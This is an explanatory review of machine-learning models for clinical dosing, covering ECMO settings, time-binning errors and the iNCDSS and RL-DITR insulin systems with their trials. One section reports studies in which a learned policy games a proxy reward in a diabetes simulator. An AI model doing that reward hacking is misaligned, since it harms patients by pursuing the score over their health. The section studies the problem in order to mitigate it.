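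The study compared three methods of predicting these labels. The first was a standard neural network. The second, XGBoost, adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The third, TabPFN, is a transformer already trained on many synthetic tables, so it can make predictions for a new dataset without further training. Each method estimated whether a variable would change and, if so, in which direction. The researchers tested the methods on each child in turn, using the other 77 as training data.

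TabPFN did best on most of the variables, by measures that give rare changes as much weight as the common label "same". Its probabilities also matched the observed frequencies most closely. The researchers conclude that it is a strong model of clinicians' behaviour. For three of the four variables, however, the result may only show that TabPFN is good at forecasting blood tests. An unusually high oxygen reading, for example, is often followed by a lower one, so a model can predict the label "decrease" without having learned anything about clinicians' behaviour.

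### Settings instead of symptoms

The group largely corrected this in its next study, *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026), which used four variables that clinicians control: the machine's blood flow, oxygen flow and oxygen concentration, and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. A recovering lung does not change any of these by itself.

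Hourly averages can still hide an action. Suppose a clinician increases the oxygen flow by 0.15 litres per minute at half past the hour. The average rises by 0.075 in that hour and by another 0.075 in the next. Neither rise exceeds the study's threshold of 0.1, so the label is "same" both times. The paper also defines an action as the change since the previous hour, but for most of these settings the state includes that same change. If the program followed this description exactly, the clone could get many of the actions directly from its input. The first study avoided this by defining an action as the change from the current hour to the next.

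The clone disagreed with the clinicians in 6% of cases. Unrestricted reinforcement learning with a stated reward disagreed in 68%, and a version with limits on rare actions disagreed in 20%. This limited version is less strict about rare actions than Matsson and colleagues' rule. It keeps their recorded probabilities, so they remain possible but can't become more common. For example, if a group of similar states contains 64 examples of "same", 12 of "increase" and 4 of "decrease", and the minimum is five examples, "decrease" keeps its recorded probability of 5%. The remaining 95% goes to whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated value.

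The researchers measured each policy's safety by how little it disagreed with past clinicians. The limited version had the best balance between estimated value and agreement, but the researchers state that neither measure establishes benefit or safety. High agreement was also easy to achieve because most labels were "same".

### How a time block can reverse cause and effect

Even when a database records every dose change, researchers can put events in the wrong order. Most divide the record into equal blocks of time and average the measurements in each block. The example below is an invented patient receiving insulin in intensive care.

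| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:30 | Glucose is 150 mg/dL, with insulin running at 2 units per hour |
| 08:20 | Glucose is 240 |
| 08:34 | A nurse raises insulin to 5 units per hour |
| 10:30 | Glucose is 160 |
| 11:40 | Glucose is 95 |
| 11:48 | The nurse lowers insulin to 1 unit per hour |

With four-hour blocks, the average insulin rate from 08:00 to 12:00 is 4.4 units per hour, and the average glucose is 165. If the state and action both come from this block, the state includes the readings of 160 and 95, which the nurse had not seen at 08:34. A clone would learn that clinicians give 4.4 units per hour at a glucose of 165, although the nurse raised the rate because glucose was 240. The two later readings resulted partly from that increase.

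Researchers can avoid this look-ahead error by taking the state from the previous block, but this introduces another error. The state is then 150, from the reading at 07:30. The high reading at 08:20, which prompted the nurse to give more insulin, falls in the block after the decision and is treated as a result of the insulin. Glucose therefore appears to rise from 150 to 165 after the treatment, when it actually fell from 240 to 95.

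Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this reversal happens in MIMIC-IV. They found 39,342 cases where an insulin increase followed a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 where a reduction followed a low reading, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Even with one-hour blocks, more than 70% of these pairs fell within a single block. This is roughly as expected, because if readings occur at random times within the hour, a 14-minute gap stays within a one-hour block 77% of the time and within a four-hour block 94% of the time.

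In an earlier simulation from *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018), the distortion was so serious that some models learned the opposite of an action's true effect. This happened when the models averaged 20 or 25 time steps together and actions depended strongly on recent measurements.

Frost and colleagues also tested the consequences with 30 virtual diabetes patients. A trained program acted as the clinician, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained a clone and two reinforcement learning methods on the records. All three did worse than the simulated clinician with four-hour blocks. Off-policy evaluation on the blocked data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. The random intervals are a limitation because real clinicians check sooner when they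 are worried.

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 medical reinforcement learning studies and found that 43 used regular time steps created during data processing. Shorter steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that policies trained with one- and two-hour steps did best overall. However, *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* warns that shorter steps can make a learned policy less stable when data are limited.

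### Insulin decisions at their recorded times

The dataset in *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) keeps the original timing and contains 376,310 decisions about insulin infusions for 12,209 MIMIC-IV patients. Each glucose measurement is a decision point because that is when a clinician would be most likely to ask a model for advice. The state is a list of up to 400 earlier events and their times, covering laboratory results, drugs, nutrition and other treatment.

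The researchers find the action by looking at the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the glucose measurement to 30 minutes after it, or until 5 minutes before the next measurement if that comes sooner. They label the decision as maintaining, stopping or changing the infusion. For the patient in the timeline, the actions are an increase of 3 units at a glucose of 240, no change at 160 and a reduction of 4 units at 95.

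This method can mislabel decisions too. If a busy nurse takes 40 minutes to respond to a high reading, the label is "maintain", even though the nurse decided to give more insulin. The researchers also removed changes of more than 5.5 units per hour from the labelled decisions to keep models within a safer range, so a cloned model has no examples of the largest adjustments.

Frost and Harris trained a clone and tested it on patients it had not seen in training.

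| Decision | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave the infusion unchanged | 0.824 |
| Stop the infusion | 0.942 |
| Decrease the rate | 0.912 |
| Increase the rate | 0.897 |

The recommended dose differed from the recorded one by an average of 0.611 units per hour. Frost and Harris suggest that the lower score for leaving the infusion unchanged reflects greater differences between clinicians. Mislabelled late responses could also contribute. The high score for stopping is partly due to the inclusion of periods when the infusion was already off. The clone's input includes this information, so it can easily rule out stopping in those periods.

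### What the insulin scores leave out

These scores measure only agreement with clinicians, so a clone could get a high score by copying their harmful habits, as in Weisenthal's statin example. Averages also give little weight to rare emergencies. The dataset has about one hypoglycaemic event for every 70 decisions, so a clone could handle hypoglycaemia badly and still score well overall.

A clone can also copy a decision without the reason that made it appropriate. When a dying patient moves to comfort care, for example, staff may stop insulin because tight glucose control no longer helps her. A clone may then learn to stop insulin for any patient with similar signs of approaching death, including one who could recover. Predicting the withdrawal correctly would raise its score. A sepsis paper from *Code Red on the Range* (2026), a session at AMIA's medical informatics conference, calls this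 "toxic mimicry" and argues that standard measures cannot detect it.

Frost and Harris did estimate benefit separately, using a stated reward that penalises both high and low glucose. Two reinforcement learning methods had higher estimated scores than the clinicians. The estimates come from the same hospital's records, and the researchers warn that clinicians may have acted on bedside visual cues missing from those records. Testing whether patients do better requires a trial, and only three of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review included one. One of the three studied insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes.

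## An insulin model trained on doctors' doses and tested in a randomised trial

Doctors in Shanghai have tested a model of insulin dosing on patients, rather than relying only on agreement scores. Their system, iNCDSS (insulin clinical decision support system), recommends doses for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes. Its developers at Zhongshan Hospital started with stored records, ran a small pilot study, and then compared the system with senior specialists in a randomised trial.

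### From recorded doses to a pilot study

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, built the system from the records of 3,275 patients, with 38,406 insulin doses. The records cover treatment in the hospital's endocrinology department from January 2013 to October 2018, according to the later trial's *Study protocol*. A language-processing model extracted information from the free-text notes, and XGBoost, a tree-based method also tried on the ECMO records, then made the best dose predictions. On test data, its root mean square error was 1.30 units of insulin, and its doses differed from the reference doses by 6.9% on average.

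iNCDSS was almost certainly trained to predict the dose that the doctor prescribed, which makes it an example of behaviour cloning. Neither the paper's abstract nor the protocol explicitly names the training target, but the protocol describes the system as designed to "mimic the insulin dosage titration by senior endocrinology physicians". The protocol also describes the system under test as based on the XGBoost model, but doesn't state whether the developers retrained the model before the trial.

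The small error of 1.30 units is weak evidence that the model learned when to change a dose, because the system takes the patient's current dose as an input and doctors often leave doses alone. Suppose a doctor leaves a patient's dose unchanged two days out of three and changes it by 2 units on the third. A rule that always repeats the previous dose would have a root mean square error of √(4/3), or 1.15 units.

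In the pilot study, iNCDSS recommended insulin doses for 23 patients for about a week, and their doctors accepted 97.8% of the recommendations. Typical daily glucose fell from 204 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 142 in the last 24, and the share of time below 70 mg/dL fell from 1.1% to 0.5%. However, the study had no comparison group. Patients admitted with poorly controlled diabetes get regular meals and supervised injections, so their glucose would probably have fallen under any competent care.

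### Five days against senior endocrinologists

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in a randomised trial, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. The trial took place in the endocrinology wards of three Shanghai hospitals in 2021 and 2022. Its 149 patients had an average age of 64 and HbA1c of 9.0%.

On the first day, doctors chose each patient's type of insulin regimen and starting dose. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 patients to iNCDSS and 74 to senior physicians for five days. Each day, iNCDSS recommended doses for the next 24 hours, and a doctor accepted or rejected them on the morning round. In the physician group, three endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses. All three co-wrote the trial paper, and one also helped develop iNCDSS. The endocrinologists knew which patients were theirs. Only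 the patients and the staff who collected the results were blinded.

All the patients wore a glucose sensor, but neither they nor their doctors could use its readings to make decisions. The main outcome was time in range, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | iNCDSS: share of time | Physicians: share of time | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
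| 70 to 180 | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| 181 to 250 | 15.7% | 18.2% | −2.5 (−6.3 to 1.3) |
| Above 250 | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| 54 to 70 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Below 54 | 0.0% (median) | 0.0% (median) | −0.2 (−0.9 to 0.4) |

The iNCDSS group also received less insulin, a median of 27.2 units a day compared with 30.2. That difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the patients' starting doses, so it doesn't show that the software was more cautious.

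### What non-inferiority means

An ordinary trial tests whether one treatment is better than another. If it finds no significant difference, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers instead set a margin in advance, the largest loss they will accept. The new treatment passes if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes losses of that size or larger.

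Ying and colleagues set the margin at 6 percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day. The interval's lower end was −2.7 points, or 39 minutes a day, so iNCDSS passed. It would also have passed with a margin of 3 points, which is reassuring because the researchers give no clinical reason for choosing 6. The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that iNCDSS is better than the physicians.

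Patients varied more than the researchers had expected, which made the trial less likely to succeed. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (margin)²,

where 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly passing a treatment that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good. The researchers assumed a standard deviation of 12 points, which requires 63 patients per group. The actual standard deviation was about 16.6, which would have required 120. With the 144 patients who had usable sensor data, software exactly as good as the physicians would have passed only about 58% of the time. The interval already reflects this larger variation, so the pass is still valid, but the estimate is imprecise.

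### Why a good copy should pass

If a model successfully copies what senior endocrinologists prescribe, patients should do about as well with the model as with the doctors, so non-inferiority is the expected result. Among patients on premixed insulin, time in range was 74.7% with iNCDSS and 74.5% with the physicians.

A model that imitates doctors can do slightly better than they do if it averages out their inconsistencies. If two doctors give similar patients 10 and 14 units, and 12 would be best for both, a model that predicts the average gives the best dose. But if the best dose is 16, the model still gives 12, and a trial against the same doctors won't reveal the error. The Shanghai trial could show that iNCDSS had copied specialist practice well enough, but not whether that practice was the best available. This is Weisenthal's objection to imitation, and a randomised trial can answer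 it only if the comparison group receives something better than the doctors' usual care.

The conditions also favoured copying. Small copying errors can compound, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound, but they had little time to do so in five days. A doctor checked the doses every morning, and every patient began on a regimen that a doctor had chosen.

For the same reasons, a less capable system might also have passed. Both groups ate the same standard meals, kept their other diabetes drugs unchanged and started from doctors' doses, so differences in daily dosing had only five days to affect the results. A third group that stayed on its starting dose would have shown how much the daily adjustments mattered. Average glucose in the iNCDSS group fell gradually over the five days, but as in the pilot study, being in hospital could have caused some of the fall.

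A system that only matches senior endocrinologists would still be valuable in hospitals that have none, but the trial did not test it there. Endocrinologists chose the regimens, and the patients were in specialist wards mainly to have their glucose controlled.

### Trials of other insulin software

In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) found seven randomised trials of such software. Judging by the descriptions, only iNCDSS learned from doctors' dosing decisions, while the other six systems rely on control algorithms, similar past cases or written rules.

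Three other trials are useful for comparison. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) tested a McGill University system that adjusts doses weekly according to the patient's own glucose readings. A 319-patient trial tested Control-IQ+, the algorithm in an automatic insulin pump, and *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* calls that trial the largest to date. Nimri and colleagues compared software with physicians over six months in 108 young people with type 1 diabetes. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a review, notes that the details of their algorithm are not fully public, so it is unclear whether it learned from doctors.

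| System | Basis for the doses | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNCDSS | Doctors' past doses | Senior endocrinologists | Time in range 76.4% against 73.6% |
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | Copy of a control algorithm | The original algorithm | Time in range 86.1% against 87.3% |
| ABC4D | Similar past cases | Ordinary dose calculator | No significant difference in time in range |
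| PEPPER | Similar past cases | Ordinary dose calculator | Time in range 62.5% against 58.4%, not significant |
| Voice assistant | Rules approved by clinicians | Usual care | 81.3% of patients reached their glucose goal, against 25.0% |
| McGill system | Patient's recent glucose | Ordinary dose calculator | HbA1c lower by 0.40 points |
| Control-IQ+ | Control algorithm | Patients' existing treatment | HbA1c lower by 0.6 points |
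| Nimri and colleagues' software | Not fully disclosed | Physicians | Non-inferior |

The results can't be used to rank the systems, because the comparison groups received such different care. The voice assistant had the most striking result but used the simplest method. Patients told it their morning glucose, and it applied a written dosing rule. Over eight weeks it changed their doses an average of 7.3 times, compared with 1.6 times for patients whose doses were adjusted by clinicians. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from adjusting insulin more often. In Shanghai, the physicians were already adjusting doses daily, which left the software less room to improve on them. A cloned model might look much better when compared with ordinary outpatient care, but a written rule might too.

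The Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas also learned by imitation, but it copies a program rather than people. Its developers trained a neural network on about 4.5 million simulated days of insulin delivery by an existing control algorithm. Imitating a program avoids several of the difficulties with hospital records. The original algorithm uses only inputs that the network can also receive, whereas a doctor may respond to signs missing from the records, such as a patient looking pale or confused. The developers can simulate dangerous states as often as they like. They can also give both programs the same inputs and compare the doses, which differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. The nearest equivalent with doctors is to ask several of them to dose the same patient independently.

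### Rare harms and the size of the trial

No patient in either group of the Shanghai trial had severe hypoglycaemia, which the researchers defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode in which the patient needed another person's help. This is good news, but 75 patients are too few to rule out a serious risk. If the true chance of an event during a five-day course is p, the chance of seeing none in 75 patients is

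(1 − p)⁷⁵.

If the true rate of severe hypoglycaemia were 4%, the trial would have had about a 5% chance of recording no events, so the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. If the rate were 1%, that chance would have been 47%. At that rate, a hospital that used the software for 5,000 patients a year would expect 50 patients to have severe hypoglycaemia.

If no events occur in n patients, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 patients without an event. Comparing two groups takes more patients. If severe hypoglycaemia affected 0.5% of patients under doctors' care and 1% with the software, a trial would need roughly 4,700 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ACCORD had more than 10,000 patients and ran for years before its investigators saw the extra deaths under intensive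 treatment.

The other trials do not fill this gap. Rodrigues and colleagues found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia in any of their seven trials, but several had very few patients, including one with six. The McGill trial also had no severe events among 42 patients who used the system for 12 weeks. Because the algorithms differ, even a long safety record for one would be weak evidence that another is safe.

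The sensor data give better evidence about milder episodes, because every patient contributes readings throughout the five days. The interval for time below 54 mg/dL extends to 0.4 percentage points more with iNCDSS, or about six minutes a day, so a large average increase in low glucose is unlikely. But one patient could have a long and dangerous episode without changing the average much. The count of severe events might also miss such an episode, because staff measured blood glucose by finger-prick before meals and at bedtime. If a patient's glucose fell to 38 mg/dL at three in the morning and they slept through it, the fall could appear in the sensor data without being counted as a severe event.

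The upper limit of 4% also applies only to patients like those in the trial. The researchers excluded people with acute complications of diabetes, severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, or planned surgery. Several of these conditions make insulin more dangerous. For example, failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, so a dose lasts longer, and a patient who fasts before an operation may need much less insulin. Ying and colleagues also did not study patients on corticosteroids or medical nutrition, both of which can change insulin needs quickly. A hospital that installed iNCDSS on every ward would be using it on many patients whose risk the trial did not measure.

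### Doctors' approval as a safeguard

Doctors in the trial adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%). Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that the system is clinically useful. A high adoption rate can mean that the advice was good or that doctors approved doses without checking them closely. The invented figures below show two wards with the same adoption rate.

| | Good advice, careful checking | Worse advice, weak checking |
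|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe recommendations | 8 | 40 |
| Unsafe recommendations rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Unsafe doses given | 0 | 32 |
| Share adopted | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The Shanghai trial was probably unlike the second ward, since dozens of unsafe doses would likely have caused more low or very high glucose readings than it recorded. More likely, most of the advice was reasonable and the doctors had few errors to catch. If so, the trial provides hardly any evidence about how well they would catch one. It would help to know why they rejected the other eight recommendations. A direct test would be to insert a few deliberately wrong doses into simulated cases and count how many the doctors reject.

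As a second check, the study protocol required two chief physicians to review the regimen whenever a patient's glucose fell below 54 mg/dL or rose above 360 mg/dL. If they disagreed with iNCDSS, the patient would leave the study and doctors would take over the dosing. The published reasons for leaving early were discharge from hospital and sensor problems, so the reviewers apparently never overruled the software. A hospital that adopted iNCDSS without this review would lack a safeguard that the trial had.

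Having a doctor confirm the dose is most useful when the doctor knows something the model does not. If a patient has been vomiting and will not eat lunch, the doctor can reduce a dose the model calculated for a normal meal. This check is less useful against errors the model learned from doctors. If a department habitually gives too little insulin at night, the model's low dose will look right to the doctor who reviews it.

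*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how insulin recommendations affect the doses doctors choose. It used a later model from the same hospital, based on the reinforcement learning system in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the model's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of three specialists.

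| Help given | Average error (units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Model's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Model's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Seeing the dose alone made the clinicians significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. When they also saw an explanation, they were significantly more accurate than without help, mainly because the less experienced clinicians improved. All the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order and saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for part of the gain.

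In ten further cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed. Junior doctors were the most vulnerable, and they are also the most likely to rely on such a system when no specialist is available. The researchers changed only the explanations, so the experiment does not show how often clinicians would reject a wrong dose. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a diagnosis experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, in which explanations also did not reliably protect them from a biased model.

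The McGill trial used confirmation more selectively. Its software sent most weekly changes straight to the patient, but a clinician had to approve any that brought the total change to more than 30% since the start of the trial or the last approved change. Clinicians approved all 50 of these without modification. Reviewing only the largest changes leaves more time for each, but unanimous approval raises the same question as in Shanghai. Patients disagreed more often, overriding 41 of the 504 weekly recommendations (8%).

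Other designs reduce the doctor's role over time or remove it. In Sun Yat-sen University's *Efficacy and Safety of an Intelligent Insulin-Dosing Decision Support System*, a completed trial of 140 patients, the software calculated doses from guidelines and doctors confirmed them at set points during the first 12 weeks. Patients who had shown they could check a dose accurately could then take over under remote supervision. Nurses received an automatic alert if morning glucose fell too low or a proposed change was too large. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared MODI, a DreaMed Diabetes app that gives dose adjustments directly to people who inject insulin for type 2 diabetes. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes these adjustments as autonomous, so patients can receive a new dose without waiting for a doctor's approval.

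## Insulin dosing that combines imitation with a glucose reward

Developers at Zhongshan Hospital designed iNCDSS to mimic senior doctors. The same hospital also built RL-DITR (reinforcement learning-based dynamic insulin titration regimen), which was meant to do better than the doctors it learned from. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes how RL-DITR learned partly from doctors' doses and partly from an explicit reward for good glucose levels. The training and test records covered 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes and 119,941 days of treatment at two Shanghai hospitals.

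### A simulated patient

A reinforcement learning program has to try out different doses, and RL-DITR does this on a learned simulator called the patient model. It divides each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. One neural network condenses the patient's history, including symptoms extracted from free-text notes, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second network takes the hidden state and an insulin dose of 1 to 40 units, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third converts the hidden state into a glucose value and the chance that it lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Training also penalises inconsistent forecasts, so that the hidden state predicted for Thursday evening is similar whether the forecast is made on Tuesday or Wednesday.

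For patients held out from training, the predicted glucose was off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL). With an error of that size, a patient whose predicted glucose is 100 mg/dL could have an actual glucose of 62 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia.

The error could be larger for doses that doctors did not give, and a policy has to explore those doses to improve on the doctors' decisions. Doctors give large doses mainly to patients who respond weakly to insulin. If the records don't fully show who these patients are, the model will underestimate how far a large dose would lower glucose in a more sensitive patient. This is another case of confounding by indication, which can be present even when the model predicts the effects of recorded doses well.

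### Two reward terms and one imitation term

Once the patient model was trained, the developers trained the policy to minimise

loss = −Σ R log π(a | s) − ε₁ Σ R̂ log π(â | s) + ε₂ × (difference between â and a),

where a is the doctor's recorded dose and â is the dose the policy proposes. R is the discounted reward that followed the recorded dose, and R̂ is the discounted reward that the patient model predicts for the proposed one.

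The first term makes a recorded dose more probable if good glucose levels followed it, and less probable if bad ones did. It has the same weakness as Smart Imitator's grades, because a dose can score well just because the patient was easy to treat. The second term does the same for the policy's own doses, using simulated results. The third is behaviour cloning. The developers set the weight ε to 1.0, but the terms have different scales, so they may not have equal influence.

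A simplified example with one dose shows what the imitation term does. Without insulin, a hypothetical patient's glucose would be 232 mg/dL. Each unit lowers it by 10, so 12 units would bring it to 112. Let m be the dose that the patient model favours and c the doctor's dose. If the program minimises (d − m)² + λ(d − c)², it will choose

d = (m + λc) / (1 + λ).

In the first case, the doctor correctly chooses 12 units, but the patient model predicts that each unit lowers glucose by only 6, so it ranks 20 units highest. In the second, the patient model correctly ranks 12 units highest, but the doctor gives only 4.

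| Weight on the doctor's dose (λ) | Patient model wrong: dose and resulting glucose | Doctor wrong: dose and resulting glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 units, 32 mg/dL | 12 units, 112 mg/dL |
| 1 | 16 units, 72 mg/dL | 8 units, 152 mg/dL |
| 3 | 14 units, 92 mg/dL | 6 units, 172 mg/dL |
| Doctor's dose only | 12 units, 112 mg/dL | 4 units, 192 mg/dL |

With λ = 1, imitation prevents a dangerous overdose in the first case but preserves half of the doctor's error in the second. The right weight depends on whether the doctor or the patient model is more reliable. That can vary from patient to patient, but RL-DITR uses one weight for everyone. Since a glucose of 32 is much more dangerous over a few hours than one of 192, it makes sense to err towards the doctor's dose.

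Imitation may restrain the system less when it is in use. To plan the next day, RL-DITR samples doses from the policy, simulates their effects, and at each step keeps the ten sequences with the highest predicted reward. The score for a sequence contains no imitation term, so doctors influence the choice only through the doses the policy tends to propose. Among those doses, the search will favour any whose benefits the patient model overestimates.

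### When similar doses lead to different glucose levels

The effects of small changes in dose can also accumulate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied reward hacking, in which a program scores well on its stated reward but does worse than an ordinary reference policy on the goal the reward was meant to represent. One test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the true reward measured the patient's health and the stated reward put too much weight on saving money on insulin. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) used the same simulator, and its reference policy was a behaviour clone trained on the doses of a standard control algorithm.

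The reference policy had a health score of −72.6 (in thousands; higher is better). A policy that optimised only the stated reward scored −599. Keeping its doses close to the reference policy's prevented this collapse, but the best score was −73.4, no improvement on the reference. A policy could give slightly less insulin each time, staying close to the reference on every dose, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised the policy for reaching combinations of glucose and dose that were rare under the reference policy, which raised the score to −47.6. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4.

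RL-DITR's imitation term compares only doses. Its developers could add a penalty for unusual glucose levels, but the penalty would rely on the patient model's predictions and would fail if those were wrong. The simulation also had no doctor to notice glucose levels drifting, whereas a doctor on a ward sees the patient's readings every day.

### A score of −1 for 69 and for 30

RL-DITR's reward depends only on glucose. The paper attributes it to a formula called the Magni risk function, but a comparison in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* shows that the constants belong to a different one, Boris Kovatchev's glucose risk formula. The brackets also appear to be misprinted. Taken literally, the published version gives −1 at every glucose level, which would leave the program nothing to optimise, so the software presumably used the original formula. *Diabetes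 Technology* gives this as

risk(b) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]²,

where b is glucose in mg/dL. RL-DITR caps the risk at 15.5 and converts it to a score:

score = 1 − risk / 7.75 if b is at least 70, and −1 if b is below 70.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | RL-DITR score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 59 | −1 |
| 54 | 18 | −1 |
| 69 | 8 | −1 |
| 70 | 8 | 0 |
| 112 | 0 | 1 |
| 160 | 4 | 0.44 |
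| 180 | 8 | 0 |
| 219 | 16 | −1 |
| 300 | 34 | −1 |

Glucose levels of 70 and 180 mg/dL are equally risky on Kovatchev's scale, as *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* notes, and the risk keeps rising as glucose falls below 70 or climbs above 180. RL-DITR's score drops suddenly at 70, which creates a strong incentive for the policy to avoid hypoglycaemia, but the score is flat below that. The reward is therefore the same at 69, which usually calls for a snack, as at 30, which can cause seizures or coma.

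The flat score matters whenever the result of a dose is uncertain. Suppose a cautious dose would certainly bring a patient to 160, which scores 0.44. A stronger dose has an 80% chance of bringing her to 112 and a 20% chance of bringing her to 35. Its expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which is higher than the cautious dose's score. If the score continued to fall with Kovatchev's risk, 35 would score about −5 and the stronger dose would average −0.2, which is lower than the cautious dose's score.

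The problem is worse for patients with very high glucose. A dose that leaves a patient's glucose at 230 scores −1, the lowest possible score. If only this reading is scored, even a dose with a 90% chance of lowering her glucose to 30 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 150 would score higher on average.

The policy also takes later glucose readings into account, and the imitation term discourages doses that doctors would not give, so the reward doesn't prove that RL-DITR gives dangerous doses. But it does mean that protection against severe rather than mild hypoglycaemia has to come mostly from the imitation term and the supervising doctor. The developers clearly consider this distinction important, because their trial counted time below 54 mg/dL and episodes of severe hypoglycaemia separately.

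Designers of other insulin controllers have added large penalties for extreme glucose values. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses Kovatchev's index and subtracts 15,000 points when predicted glucose is 39 or lower. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) subtracts 100,000 if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000. The simulation stopped at those extremes and the reward was otherwise always negative, so without the penalty a program could have improved its total by ending the simulation early.

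A reward that penalises low glucose heavily can make a policy too cautious. In that study's simulations, typical time in hypoglycaemia fell from 1.98% under a standard controller to 0.73% under the learned policy, while time above 180 mg/dL rose from 24.7% to 26.2%. Many doctors would accept that trade-off, but RL-DITR's reward cannot represent the part that concerns severe episodes.

### Agreement with doctors

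The developers first compared RL-DITR's doses with those that doctors had prescribed. The average difference was 1.10 units on held-out patients and 1.20 on an external test set. RL-DITR's doses were closer to the doctors' than those of several purely supervised networks. Agreement with doctors is an odd way to show the value of a reward, since a policy that found better doses than theirs would differ from them more. The closer match may have come simply from learning to predict glucose, which could have given RL-DITR a better description of each patient.

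They also found that patients' glucose was best controlled when the doctor's dose was close to the software's. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown why this comparison is misleading. In their sepsis data, mortality was lowest when the dose given matched the learned policy's recommendation. But they found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, because the sickest patients received the largest doses. With insulin, a stable patient often stays on the same dose. Almost any sensible program can predict that dose, and the patient's glucose will probably be good regardless of what the program recommends.

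The next test included 15 physicians and 40 past patients. A panel of three endocrinologists with at least 15 years' experience chose reference doses for 226 insulin injections.

| Source of the dose | Average difference from the panel (units) |
|---|---|
| Senior physicians (8 to 20 years' experience) | 0.95 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Intermediate physicians (4 to 7 years) | 1.27 |
| Junior physicians (1 to 3 years) | 1.46 |

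The panel also rated the plans without knowing who had made them. It scored RL-DITR's plans above those of the junior and intermediate physicians for effectiveness, safety and acceptability, and slightly below those of the senior physicians. All three panel members came from Zhongshan Hospital, which also supplied training records, so RL-DITR could have learned the local style of dosing.

These comparisons suggest that RL-DITR could help a junior doctor dose more like a specialist. They cannot show that it doses better than specialists, because they treat the specialists' doses as correct. If the panel recommends 10 units when 14 would have controlled the patient's glucose better, a system that recommends 14 has an error of 4 units, while one that recommends 10 has no error.

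A direct comparison of plans avoids this limit, since experts can prefer the software's plan to a doctor's. In a second blinded review, with patients from a third hospital, experts preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating physician's 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. This is better evidence of improvement than a small dose error. But the experts were judging how the plans looked, and nobody could observe what the software's plan would have done to the patient. If specialists share a mistaken belief about dosing, they will favor plans that follow it.

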